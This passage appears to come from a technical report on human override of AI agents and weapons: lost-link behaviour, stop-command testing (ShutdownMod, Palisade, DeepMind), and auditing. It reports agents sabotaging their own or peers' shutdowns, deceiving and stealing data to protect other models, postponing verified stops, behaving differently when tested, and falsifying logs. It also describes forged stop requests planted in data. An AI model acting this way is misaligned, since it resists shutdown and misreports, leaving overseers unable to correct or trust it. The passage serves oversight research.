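All of these figures hold only if messages are lost independently, but jammers, hills and buildings make messages fail together. Suppose the link loses every signal for 10 seconds in each 100 and none the rest of the time. The average loss is still 10%, but an agent that halts after three misses now stops every 100 seconds, and so does one that waits three seconds longer and halts after six. To keep running through the gaps, the agent would have to tolerate ten misses, and then it could run for 11 seconds without contact.

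Repeating a stop command also becomes less effective. Three copies sent within a second will usually all arrive or all fail, so the chance of losing them all is close to 10%, about a hundred times what it would be if losses were independent. Spreading the copies over more than ten seconds would get one through, but the stop would come later. Engineers therefore need to know how long a link's outages last, as well as what share of messages it loses.

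The worst case is a jammer who transmits only when the operator sends a stop command. Even if the link has delivered 99.9% of its messages for months, the probability that the stop arrives is then close to zero. A designer can make such selective jamming much harder by sending encrypted messages of equal length at fixed intervals, so that an outsider can't distinguish a stop from a routine heartbeat message. To be sure of blocking the stop, the jammer then has to block all the traffic, which triggers the agent's default action for when messages stop arriving.

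A second channel helps if one jammer can't block both. Two radios on neighbouring frequencies may fail together, as may two stop buttons that share a server. A cable and a radio are a better pair, though a robot that moves around a warehouse can't always use a cable.

### What aircraft and machines do

An uncrewed aircraft usually combines several defaults. Its crew programs a lost-link plan before take-off. If contact fails, the aircraft flies to a chosen point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and eventually heads for a landing site. In the United States it can also set its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic control, to code 7400, which signals a lost link. Controllers can then clear its path, as long as it follows the plan they have. A learned policy might save fuel by improvising a shorter route home, but nobody on the ground would know where the aircraft was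 going.

Factory machinery usually halts when it loses its control signal. EU machinery law requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals, including when communication fails. Otherwise, the emergency stop on a crane's remote control would be useless once the remote's battery ran flat. The rule also causes some false stops, which are acceptable for a crane whose brakes hold the load but less so for anything that must keep moving to stay safe.

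### Directive 3000.09

The question is hardest for weapons, because an enemy has every reason to jam them and a wrong action can't be undone. The US Department of Defense sets out its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, from semi-autonomous ones, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the first definition, but the directive defines an operator as a person.

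The 2023 text has no clause specifically about loss of communications. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not, after losing contact, select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It did not require the weapon to halt, so the weapon could still attack a target the operator had selected before the link failed.

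Other provisions in the 2023 text now have to serve this purpose. One requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator, and without a link it can only terminate. A weapon that loses contact but stays within its limits may continue. In the terms of the earlier table, the default is to proceed within the limits and halt outside them.

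Under the definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode. Senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before use, unless it fell under an exemption, such as the one for operator-supervised defence of bases and vehicles against materiel targets. The 2012 clause required designs that ruled out this behaviour, but it is now possible with approval, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

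The directive sets a stricter standard for weapons it calls "operator-supervised". Their design must let the operator intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure. Under these definitions, a weapon whose only stop command travels by radio probably should not count as operator-supervised where an enemy can jam that radio. The directive doesn't say this explicitly, and a manufacturer's lawyer might read it differently. The definition of failure also makes clear that the aim is not to minimize risk "by never engaging targets".

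This 2023 text may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, making the deadline 3 September 2026, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check for a successor. In a letter to the defence secretary, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the rewrite. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons allow for termination and resist manipulation. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded Pentagon systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such an attack would rely on forgery rather than jamming, and if a weapon always proceeded after losing its link, the operator would have little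 chance to correct it.

### The last 500 metres

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. A major reason is that both armies try to jam the radio links of incoming drones. Even without jamming, a drone often loses its signal close to the ground, just when its pilot needs to steer precisely. Some makers added software that keeps following the chosen target after the link fails. Others connected the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect.

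These two answers to jamming have opposite effects on the veto. The cable preserves it until the cable breaks, while the software lets the drone attack without a link, so a veto may never reach it. At 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. The operator can call off the attack during that time only if the link survives and the designer has kept an abort command. If the defender's jammer has cut the link, the drone still attacks, and the operator can no longer spare the target.

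Software that only follows a target picked by the pilot can do little about the link, so the gain of 0.3 under "proceed" doesn't affect its behaviour. That could change if makers trained a policy to choose its own route over a longer distance and rewarded it for hits. In training, routes behind hills would avoid some vetoes and so earn more reward.

### Whether consent before launch is enough

Some military writers think that the judgement a person makes when authorising force, before anyone deploys the weapon, matters much more than a veto after launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase human "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. A gunner can't recall a shell, for instance. The article adds that US forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If every attack needed a working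 link, the enemy could stop attacks by jamming it.

American doctrine is moving in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The principles describe systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raise the possibility that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a person monitoring a weapon can override it only if their commands still reach it.

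The opposing view is that somebody must judge the situation at the moment of the attack. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that this is true of ground combat, where civilians, rubble and disguised fighters share the same street. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In 2009, when he led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, two Rangers were wounded after he authorised fire on the wrong location. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy.

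This story is an odd defence of human judgement, because the human was present, well informed and wrong. Ramos himself says an AI system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped. What happened next may be a better argument for his side. He learned of the mistake because someone radioed in a panic, and a weapon out of contact can't receive such a call.

Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly consent goes out of date. Suppose that each minute after launch there is a 1% chance of an event that would change the operator's mind, such as a school bus stopping beside the target. The chance that she would no longer consent is then about 0.3% after 20 seconds, 26% after 30 minutes and 91% after four hours. The chance per minute will be far lower for a warship in mid-ocean than for a house in a city, which fits the distinction Ramos draws.

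The same reasoning applies to the agent's incentive to lose the link. If the operator refuses 30 attacks in 100, and 28 of those refusals come before launch, only two depend on later events. Losing the link after launch then raises the agent's expected reward under "proceed" by 0.02 instead of 0.3. If 20 of the refusals depended on later events, the gain would be 0.2, and consent before launch would replace only a third of the operator's veto.

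Consent before launch is therefore most defensible when, like the signed payment approval, it covers one action and expires early. The directive's limits on time and area are a version of this, but a bus can still enter the area during the permitted time. An operator who expects to lose the link can compensate by narrowing the target, the area and the time, though a city street can change within the 20 seconds of a drone's final approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants to ban all use of autonomous weapons against people.

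Governments have not settled the matter. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy need updating. Mother Jones reports that at talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules to be adopted quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and any decision had to be unanimous. The countries gave themselves two more years to produce proposals, which may be optional.

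## Testing whether the agent stops

An agent can receive a stop command on time, with a valid signature, and still keep working. The operator can enforce the stop from outside, but often only the agent can leave a half-finished job in good order, so its compliance is worth measuring. Testers can't read a learned policy the way they read ordinary code, so they have to interrupt the agent and watch what it does.

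A test plan has four stages. The tester chooses the tasks and when to interrupt them, sends the agent both genuine and forged stop commands, and records what it does next. The last stage is a drill with a real operator and a real command channel, in which some work is already queued or delegated when the stop command is sent.

### Choosing tasks and moments

Building every test situation by hand is slow, and results from a handful of situations may not generalize to other kinds of work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses recordings of agents at work. The software cuts a recording off partway through a job, adds a stop request and gives the conversation to the model under test. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the software to check the request's signature. If the model proposes a command that would continue the work, the software blocks it.

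The team took 50 recordings from each of three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes faults in existing software. Terminal-Bench 2 consists of hard jobs on the command line, and SWE-chat of real developers' conversations with a coding agent. The team interrupted each recording at ten positions, using six requests:

- a plain instruction to stop now;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
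- a production incident that needs the agent's computing resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- a cancelled task;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process).

With seven models, that makes 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests. The table gives the share of requests with which the model did not comply. Biyani and colleagues count postponing, refusing or proposing more work as non-compliance.

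| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen disobeyed about one stop request in 110 on SWE-bench but about one in nine on Terminal-Bench, so testing it only on SWE-bench would have led a buyer to expect far more obedience than it showed on Terminal-Bench. The three task collections also differ in how the request reaches the model and in their scoring rules, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap.

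The wording of the stop request matters as much as the task. After a plain "stop now", Qwen's rate was 0.2% on SWE-bench, 3.5% on Terminal-Bench and 18.2% on SWE-chat. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen did worst after the production-incident request, at 27.5%. An average over the six requests is useful only if operators use all six about equally. If they type a plain "stop now" nine times in ten and cancel the task otherwise, Qwen's expected rate on SWE-chat is 0.9 × 18.2% + 0.1 × 1.0% = 16.5%, compared with the six-request average of 6.1%.

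The worst moment to interrupt varies. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 6.1% in the last. Across the models, claims that the job was nearly finished became more common towards the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious as the job went on. A test that always interrupts at the halfway point would miss both extremes.

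Biyani and colleagues chose their positions at random, which gives a fair average but may miss rare and important moments. A tester should also choose some positions deliberately, such as halfway through moving a customer database or just before an irreversible payment.

### Counting actions, not words

Models that kept working on the two benchmarks usually just proposed the next command. Explicit postponements and refusals made up only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench, so a tester who searched the transcripts for refusals would miss most of the failures there. On SWE-chat, explicit postponements and refusals made up 70.5% of non-compliant responses.

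A model can also agree to stop but fail to do so. In nearly half of the cases where models disobeyed the plain "stop now" on SWE-chat, they accepted the request in words but selected "postpone". Almost all of these failures came from Qwen, so its 18.2% partly reflects choosing the wrong command rather than reluctance to stop. The result is the same for the operator, because the software records a delay instead of a stop. A designer might easily fix this by removing the option to postpone.

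Some responses contained neither a stop nor any further work, because they were empty or badly formatted. Biyani and colleagues leave these out of their non-compliance rate, but an operator needs to know how often the agent stops, and ranking the models by that measure changes their order. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen registered a stop after 73.9% of requests and DeepSeek after 71.5%, so DeepSeek did worse than Qwen. Fable 5, with a non-compliance rate of zero, registered a stop 93.9% of the time. The team also excluded 2.4% of Terminal-Bench responses because of one formatting error. A harness that treated every unclear answer as a stop would fix most of these failures to register a stop, but would also register some false stops.

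The tester should record at least four results separately: the agent stops, it explicitly postpones or refuses, it keeps working, or it gives no clear answer. If the agent acts before it stops, the tester should also record how many actions it took and what they did.

### Genuine stops and planted ones

The test has to include forged stop commands as well as genuine ones. An agent that halts whenever it reads the word "stop" would pass every test that uses only genuine commands, but anyone who could send it a message could shut it down. The agent also needs some way to tell genuine commands from forged ones, such as a signature.

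Agents sometimes failed to comply even after the software had confirmed from the signature that a request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, for example, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was authentic, then postponed it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted".

The 61% overstates the problem, because models on SWE-chat successfully checked nearly three quarters of all requests. On SWE-chat, Qwen disobeyed 5.4% of the requests it had verified and 12.3% of the others. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 1.8% and 28.7%. The models chose whether to check, so these numbers don't prove that checking makes a model more obedient. But doubts about the sender can't easily explain a refusal that follows a successful check.

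Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller version without signatures, with one position for each task and request. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% in that version and 11.7% in the main test, but the figures are not quite comparable because the smaller version counts unclear answers as non-compliance. Registered stops are a fairer comparison. Qwen stopped after 73.9% of requests with the signature check and 52.5% without it, so its failures roughly doubled. Fable 5's stop rate fell from 93.9% with the check to 77.0% without it. DeepSeek, however, stopped after 71.5% of requests with the check and 93.3% without it, so adding a signature check can also create new ways to fail.

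To forge stops, the team hid the human overseer's request in files and query results that the agent had to read for its task. The next table compares forged and genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, all without a signature check.

| Model | Stopped, all six genuine requests | Stopped, genuine overseer request | Stopped, same request planted in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
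| Grok 4.6 | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents can't check the source of a request, reducing obedience to forged requests comes with ignoring more genuine ones, and vice versa. The first and last columns broadly support this. Gemini obeyed nearly every request, including most of the forgeries, while Qwen obeyed none of the forgeries but ignored almost half of the genuine requests.

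The trade-off looks less strict in the middle column. The planted requests all used the overseer's wording, and five models obeyed every genuine request with that wording, although they differed widely on the planted ones. DeepSeek and Kimi ignored 27 of the 32 planted requests, and Fable 5 ignored 31 while obeying 48 of 50 genuine requests. So a model can partly tell planted requests from genuine ones by noticing where the text appears. But this defence is fragile because an attacker who learns what a genuine request looks like can imitate it. The team did not test planted requests refined to deceive a particular model.

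A simple calculation shows what the agent faces without a signature. Suppose a missed stop costs M, a false stop costs F, and the probability that a request is genuine is g. Stopping is the better choice when

g × M > (1 − g) × F, or g > F ÷ (M + F).

If ignoring a genuine stop request costs €9,000 and obeying a false one costs €100 in lost work, the agent should stop whenever g, the probability that the request is genuine, is above about 1.1%. It should therefore obey almost any plausible request. But if someone sends more than 90 forgeries for every genuine request, g falls below that limit, and the agent does better by ignoring them all, including the genuine one. A reliable signature avoids this problem because the agent no longer has to guess which requests are genuine.

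### Resistance or unclear instructions?

Counting how often an agent fails to stop doesn't explain why it fails, and the best-known tests of this kind led to a dispute about how to interpret them. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would soon shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of the first 100 runs.

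In those runs, nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown. When the team added an instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished, codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs. The work appeared in a journal in 2026.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

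| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including attempts to save results or hand in the answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily commit sabotage in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not try to avoid shutdown in any of 500 runs.

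BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication from a one-week project. It used Schlatter and colleagues' software and measure, with 100 runs of o4-mini for each set of instructions. The model prevented the shutdown in about 15% of runs with the original instructions, compared with 23.4% in Schlatter and colleagues' 1,000 runs. It prevented the shutdown in none of the runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

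These results are strong evidence that the models were trying to finish the maths problems. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped, and Gemini didn't. Google DeepMind cautions that resistance could return in a modified test, that a mild preference for staying in operation would be hard to detect when wording has such large effects, and that the models may have realised that nothing really threatened them.

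One reader who commented on the Google DeepMind article objected to the diagnosis of "ambiguity". The reader argued that the model reasons, as theorists had predicted, that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and that a clear instruction outweighs this reasoning without removing it. The reply was that reasoning this way about one particular task is far from a general tendency to stay in operation. Both sides agree on what happened in the tests but disagree about whether more capable models, working on longer tasks, will apply the same reasoning more widely. Neither set of runs can settle that question.

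For someone building an override, the dispute matters mostly because it affects how to fix the problem. Telling an agent that a stop outranks its task is easy and clearly helps, so every agent should have that instruction. But the results depend too much on the exact wording. Schlatter and colleagues also tried instructions that put shutdown first, and some models still resisted. When Google DeepMind tried those instructions in its own test, they worked less well than its own version. An operator in a hurry is unlikely to find the best phrasing, so the test should include the clumsy instructions that people actually write.

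Unclear priorities may explain part of the ShutdownMod results too. The software gave the models the options to stop, postpone or refuse, without specifying that a genuine stop took priority over the task. A second model sorted the reasons given in the non-compliant responses. In 39% of these responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first. On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in more than half. Kimi treated the budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Kimi seems to have misunderstood what the operator wanted, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behavior.

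### Testing agents in a team

Even when an agent obeys a command to stop, another agent can interfere. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in groups to see whether one agent would sabotage another's shutdown. According to Financial Express, this happened in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs.

etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers only asked the agents to explore their surroundings, to rule out the possibility that they sabotaged shutdowns to protect unfinished work. Sabotage was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown looked more final, and less common when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger to the others. An explicit ban on interfering reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it.

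Two other changes worked better. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the sabotage almost completely, unless the task itself triggered the shutdown. Presenting shutdown as a routine event also reduced sabotage considerably. The 38.3% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a team of agents busy processing invoices. It may be a better guide to idle agents that have access to one another's controls, which a company can prevent by removing that access.

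The study was published in September 2026, and earlier studies had similar findings. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about a shutdown. When the situation included another AI system, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Not every model behaved this way, and one of the three patterns observed was full compliance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research from two University of California campuses in which models used deception, data theft and sabotage to keep other models from being switched off.

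These behavioural results don't establish that the agents feel loyalty. Models learn from stories about loyal companions as well as from manuals, and some may have treated the test as a story. Agrawal and colleagues also showed that purely calculating agents that defer when alone may not do so in a group. Whatever the cause, a company that runs its agents in teams has to test them in teams. It should also avoid relying on one agent to shut down another unless something outside both can complete the shutdown.

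### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent fails to stop with probability p, and the tester runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence, and for large n it is about

3 ÷ n.

About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would support the claim that the agent fails at most about once in 1,000 stops. The owner who accepted one missed stop in ten years could tolerate a failure probability of 0.005. Showing that the agent alone meets this figure takes about 600 independent runs without a failure, or about 950 if one run fails. Failures by the operator and the command channel count toward the same 0.005, so the agent's own failure probability has to be lower.

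Fable 5 never failed to comply in 3,000 runs on Terminal-Bench, but the runs were not independent because they came from 50 tasks, with 60 runs on each. If the model's reaction depended only on the task, all 60 runs on a task would give the same result, and the tester would have 50 observations instead of 3,000. The upper bound on the non-compliance rate would then be 5.8%.

The models that did fail show how much the runs overlap. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%, also from 3,000 runs. If these had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.9% to 4.3%. Biyani and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling whole tasks, which allows for the overlap, and it runs from 1.5% to 6.2%. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.012, so the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

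0.036 × 0.964 ÷ 0.012² ≈ 240.

The next table shows what 3,000 clean runs on 50 tasks would prove with different amounts of overlap.

| Overlap between runs on the same task | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| As in Qwen's results on Terminal-Bench | about 890 | 0.34% |
| As in DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench | about 240 | 1.2% |
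| Complete | 50 | 5.8% |

When a model has no observed failures, nobody can tell which row applies. Resampling doesn't help, because every new sample also contains no failures, so the interval shrinks to exactly zero. Biyani and colleagues warn that such an interval doesn't show that the risk is zero.

Adding tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. With as much overlap as in DeepSeek's results, 3,000 runs spread over 600 tasks, five on each, would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent runs instead of 240. Recordings make this practical because each new one supplies another task.

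Repeating one request on one set of tasks can be badly misleading. In a further test without signatures, the team gave 19 models the plain "stop now" on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fable 5 was one of seven that stopped every time. Yet on Terminal-Bench, also without signatures, it failed to stop after 70% of the budget warnings. A confidence interval calculated from the SWE-bench results could not have predicted this, because it covers only situations like those sampled. If an agent obstructs a stop only when it has administrator rights, tests without those rights will not reveal the problem, however many times they are run.

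### What stop tests miss

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always stops in those, but disobeys 20% of stop commands otherwise. Its measured non-compliance rate would be 0.05 × 20% = 1% in tests, but 20% in real use.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model that treats getting past the shutdown as the puzzle may resist in the test but comply in real use.

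Biyani and colleagues estimated how recognisable their tests were by asking two other language models how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The models answered on a scale from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly a test).

| Source | Before the stop request | With the stop request and response |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
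| SWE-chat | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The benchmark tasks look like tests even before anyone asks the agent to stop. The developers' conversations don't, but adding a stop request makes them look much more suspicious, perhaps because developers rarely send a signed shutdown order in the middle of a repair. The score was 0.74 when the request came late in the conversation and 0.85 when it came early. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as genuine as real work to the two outside models that judged them. This is encouraging, but the models under test may have been better or worse at telling the difference.

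A company can make its tests harder for agents to recognise by using recordings of its own agents and the words its operators use. Operators can also regularly pause agents for ordinary reasons, so that a test pause does not stand out. If the September study is right, treating shutdown as routine may also reduce sabotage.

ShutdownMod also begins when the request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that keeps the operator from making one. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator like this would score as fully compliant. A tester can look for this by giving two groups of operators the same planted faults. Suppose operators who read an independent log ask for a stop in 90 of 100 cases, and those who read the agent's own reports ask in only 60. If the agent obeys every request, its compliance is 100% in both groups, but it carries on in 10 cases in the first group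 and 40 in the second. The tester would then have to find out whether the reports were misleading or just badly written. For agents that might tamper with the stop mechanism itself, Biyani and colleagues suggest placing the mechanism inside the test environment, as Schlatter and colleagues did.

The third gap concerns goals the agent acquired in training. In ShutdownMod, any reason to continue comes from the task in the conversation, such as a repair that is almost finished. A policy shaped by reward may also favour outcomes the prompt doesn't mention, and a stop test reveals this only if stopping would affect such an outcome. Biyani and colleagues propose testing "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a harmful goal. If the test misses a goal the researchers know is there, its clean results on other models deserve less trust.

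Further training can also undo a good result, as it would have in the off-switch grid world. The test therefore has to come after the last round of training, and a supplier who updates the model has to repeat the test. An agent that keeps learning while in use needs testing for as long as it learns.

### Drilling the whole chain

Replaying recordings shows how a model responds, but it doesn't stop a running process. Biyani and colleagues note that a registered stop in their test doesn't establish that such a process would end and stay ended. The company has to stop a working system to find that out.

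In what Homeland Security Newswire calls a stand-down drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can't get into any system and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends holding the drill while agents are working as a team, and giving them no access to the organisation's systems until they pass.

A drill for the purchasing agent in the earlier example has to cover all three payments (sent, queued and delegated). The test team sets them up again, this time to an account the company controls. It then plants a fault the operator ought to notice, such as a changed bank account number, without telling her when. The team measures the time from when the fault appears until the last payment is safe. It also records when the operator notices the fault, decides what to do and sends the command, and when each part of the system halts, to see which steps take the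 most time.

Afterwards, the team checks directly whether the agent has stopped instead of asking it. The team tries the agent's old credentials, looks in the payment queue and examines the helper's server. It also waits, in case an unexpired token, a scheduled job or an automatic restart lets the work continue. When the operator allows work to resume, the team checks that the restarted agent doesn't pay the same invoice twice.

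When the agent obeys a stop request, a drill can miss a broken safeguard, because the agent's compliance may be all that stopped the payments. In some drills, the team should therefore replace the agent with a simple program that ignores every request to stop and keeps trying to pay. If the money still leaves the account, the outside controls have failed, even if the real model scored well. Other drills should include a forged stop request in the operator's name, so that the company learns what an outsider could halt.

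Drills are too expensive to run often enough to prove a low failure rate. After 20 without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Drills are useful for finding faults that no test of a single part would reveal, such as a helper nobody listed or an operator who doesn't know that she may freeze the account. The company can measure the model, the command channel and the operator's detection rate separately, with many more trials of each. If the drills then fail more often than expected from those measurements, the parts are probably not failing independently, and the company should look for whatever they share.

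## Auditing an override and what the law requires

A drill shows whether an override worked on one day, under conditions the company chose. An auditor checks whether it also works in ordinary use and whether the company's evidence is sound. Lawmakers are becoming interested in such checks, but most rules that would require them are still proposals.

### What an auditor adds to a test

An outside auditor can choose which cases to examine and can report a failure the company would rather keep quiet. The auditor is less independent if the company picks and pays it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Experts advising California have suggested that state officials could assign the auditors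 instead.

An audit also covers stops that occur in real operation. Testers choose when a test happens, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A real request can arrive at three in the morning, when the usual operator is on holiday and her deputy has never logged in.

The auditor must also check that the company tested the system it now uses. A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, permissions and gateway rules. For files that the company holds, the auditor can compare hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does. This doesn't work for a model on a supplier's servers, so the company has to rely on the supplier to identify each version and announce changes. The auditor also needs to check users' settings. If 8 of an agent's 100 users have switched to approving everything automatically, a test of the approval gate applies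 only to the other 92.

### The records

Suppose a purchasing agent asks to pay a supplier €6,000 and the operator refuses. An auditor needs the following records to reconstruct what happened.

| Record | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10:00:00, number 812, pay €6,000 to a named supplier | Whether every action that needed consent reached the gate |
| What the operator saw | Amount, recipient and a warning that the bank account had changed | Whether she could have spotted the problem |
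| Time taken | Opened at 10:00:20, decided at 10:00:32 | Whether she had time to read it |
| Command | Veto, signed with her key | Who made the decision |
| Arrival | Gate accepted the veto at 10:00:33 | Delays and losses on the way |
| Effect | No payment on the next day's bank statement | Whether the veto worked |
| Gaps | No entries between 10:12 and 10:19 | Whether something happened that nobody recorded |

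The company should save the screen exactly as the operator saw it, because a later reconstruction may include information she didn't have. It should also keep recording after the stop, because a log that ends there would show a successful stop even if the stop later failed. Perez describes a freight train whose engineer parked it for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The hand brakes alone couldn't hold the train, and it rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

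Numbering log entries consecutively makes missing ones visible. If the auditor can't explain a gap, they shouldn't resolve it in the company's favor. For instance, if the log contains 12 vetoes but proof of effect for only 11, the company can claim only 11 successes.

### Why the agent must not write the log

An agent that can write to the log can make a failed override look like a working one, even without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards a payment whenever the log contains the operator's consent, a false entry earns the agent the same reward as real consent. This is a practical concern because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of some transcripts.

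The gateway, the operator's console and the payment system should therefore each send their own entries to a machine where the agent has no account. That machine should accept new entries but refuse to change old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that altering an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Somebody who controls the machine could still rebuild the whole chain, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor. This also makes it harder for a manager to alter the log after an accident.

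The agent's own account of its work is worth keeping in a separate file, so that an auditor can compare it with the gateway's records. If the agent reports 40 payments and the gateway recorded 41, the auditor knows to look for the payment missing from the agent's account.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor examines three months of the purchasing agent's work (the figures are invented). The operator approved 10,000 real requests and vetoed 12, and her median decision time was 3 seconds. The auditor also planted 40 bad requests, and the operator caught 22 of them.

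By itself, the veto rate of about 0.12% is as uninformative as Claude Code's approval rate was. The table shows that a good agent with an attentive operator and a bad agent with an inattentive one can both produce 12 correct vetoes.

| Operator's detection rate | Harmful requests | Vetoed | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 55% | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 108 |

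The planted requests help tell these apart. The operator caught 55% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69%. If she catches real harmful requests at the same rate, she probably approved about 10 of them. The ends of the interval give a range of 5 to 18, but the real uncertainty is larger because 12 vetoes is also a small number.

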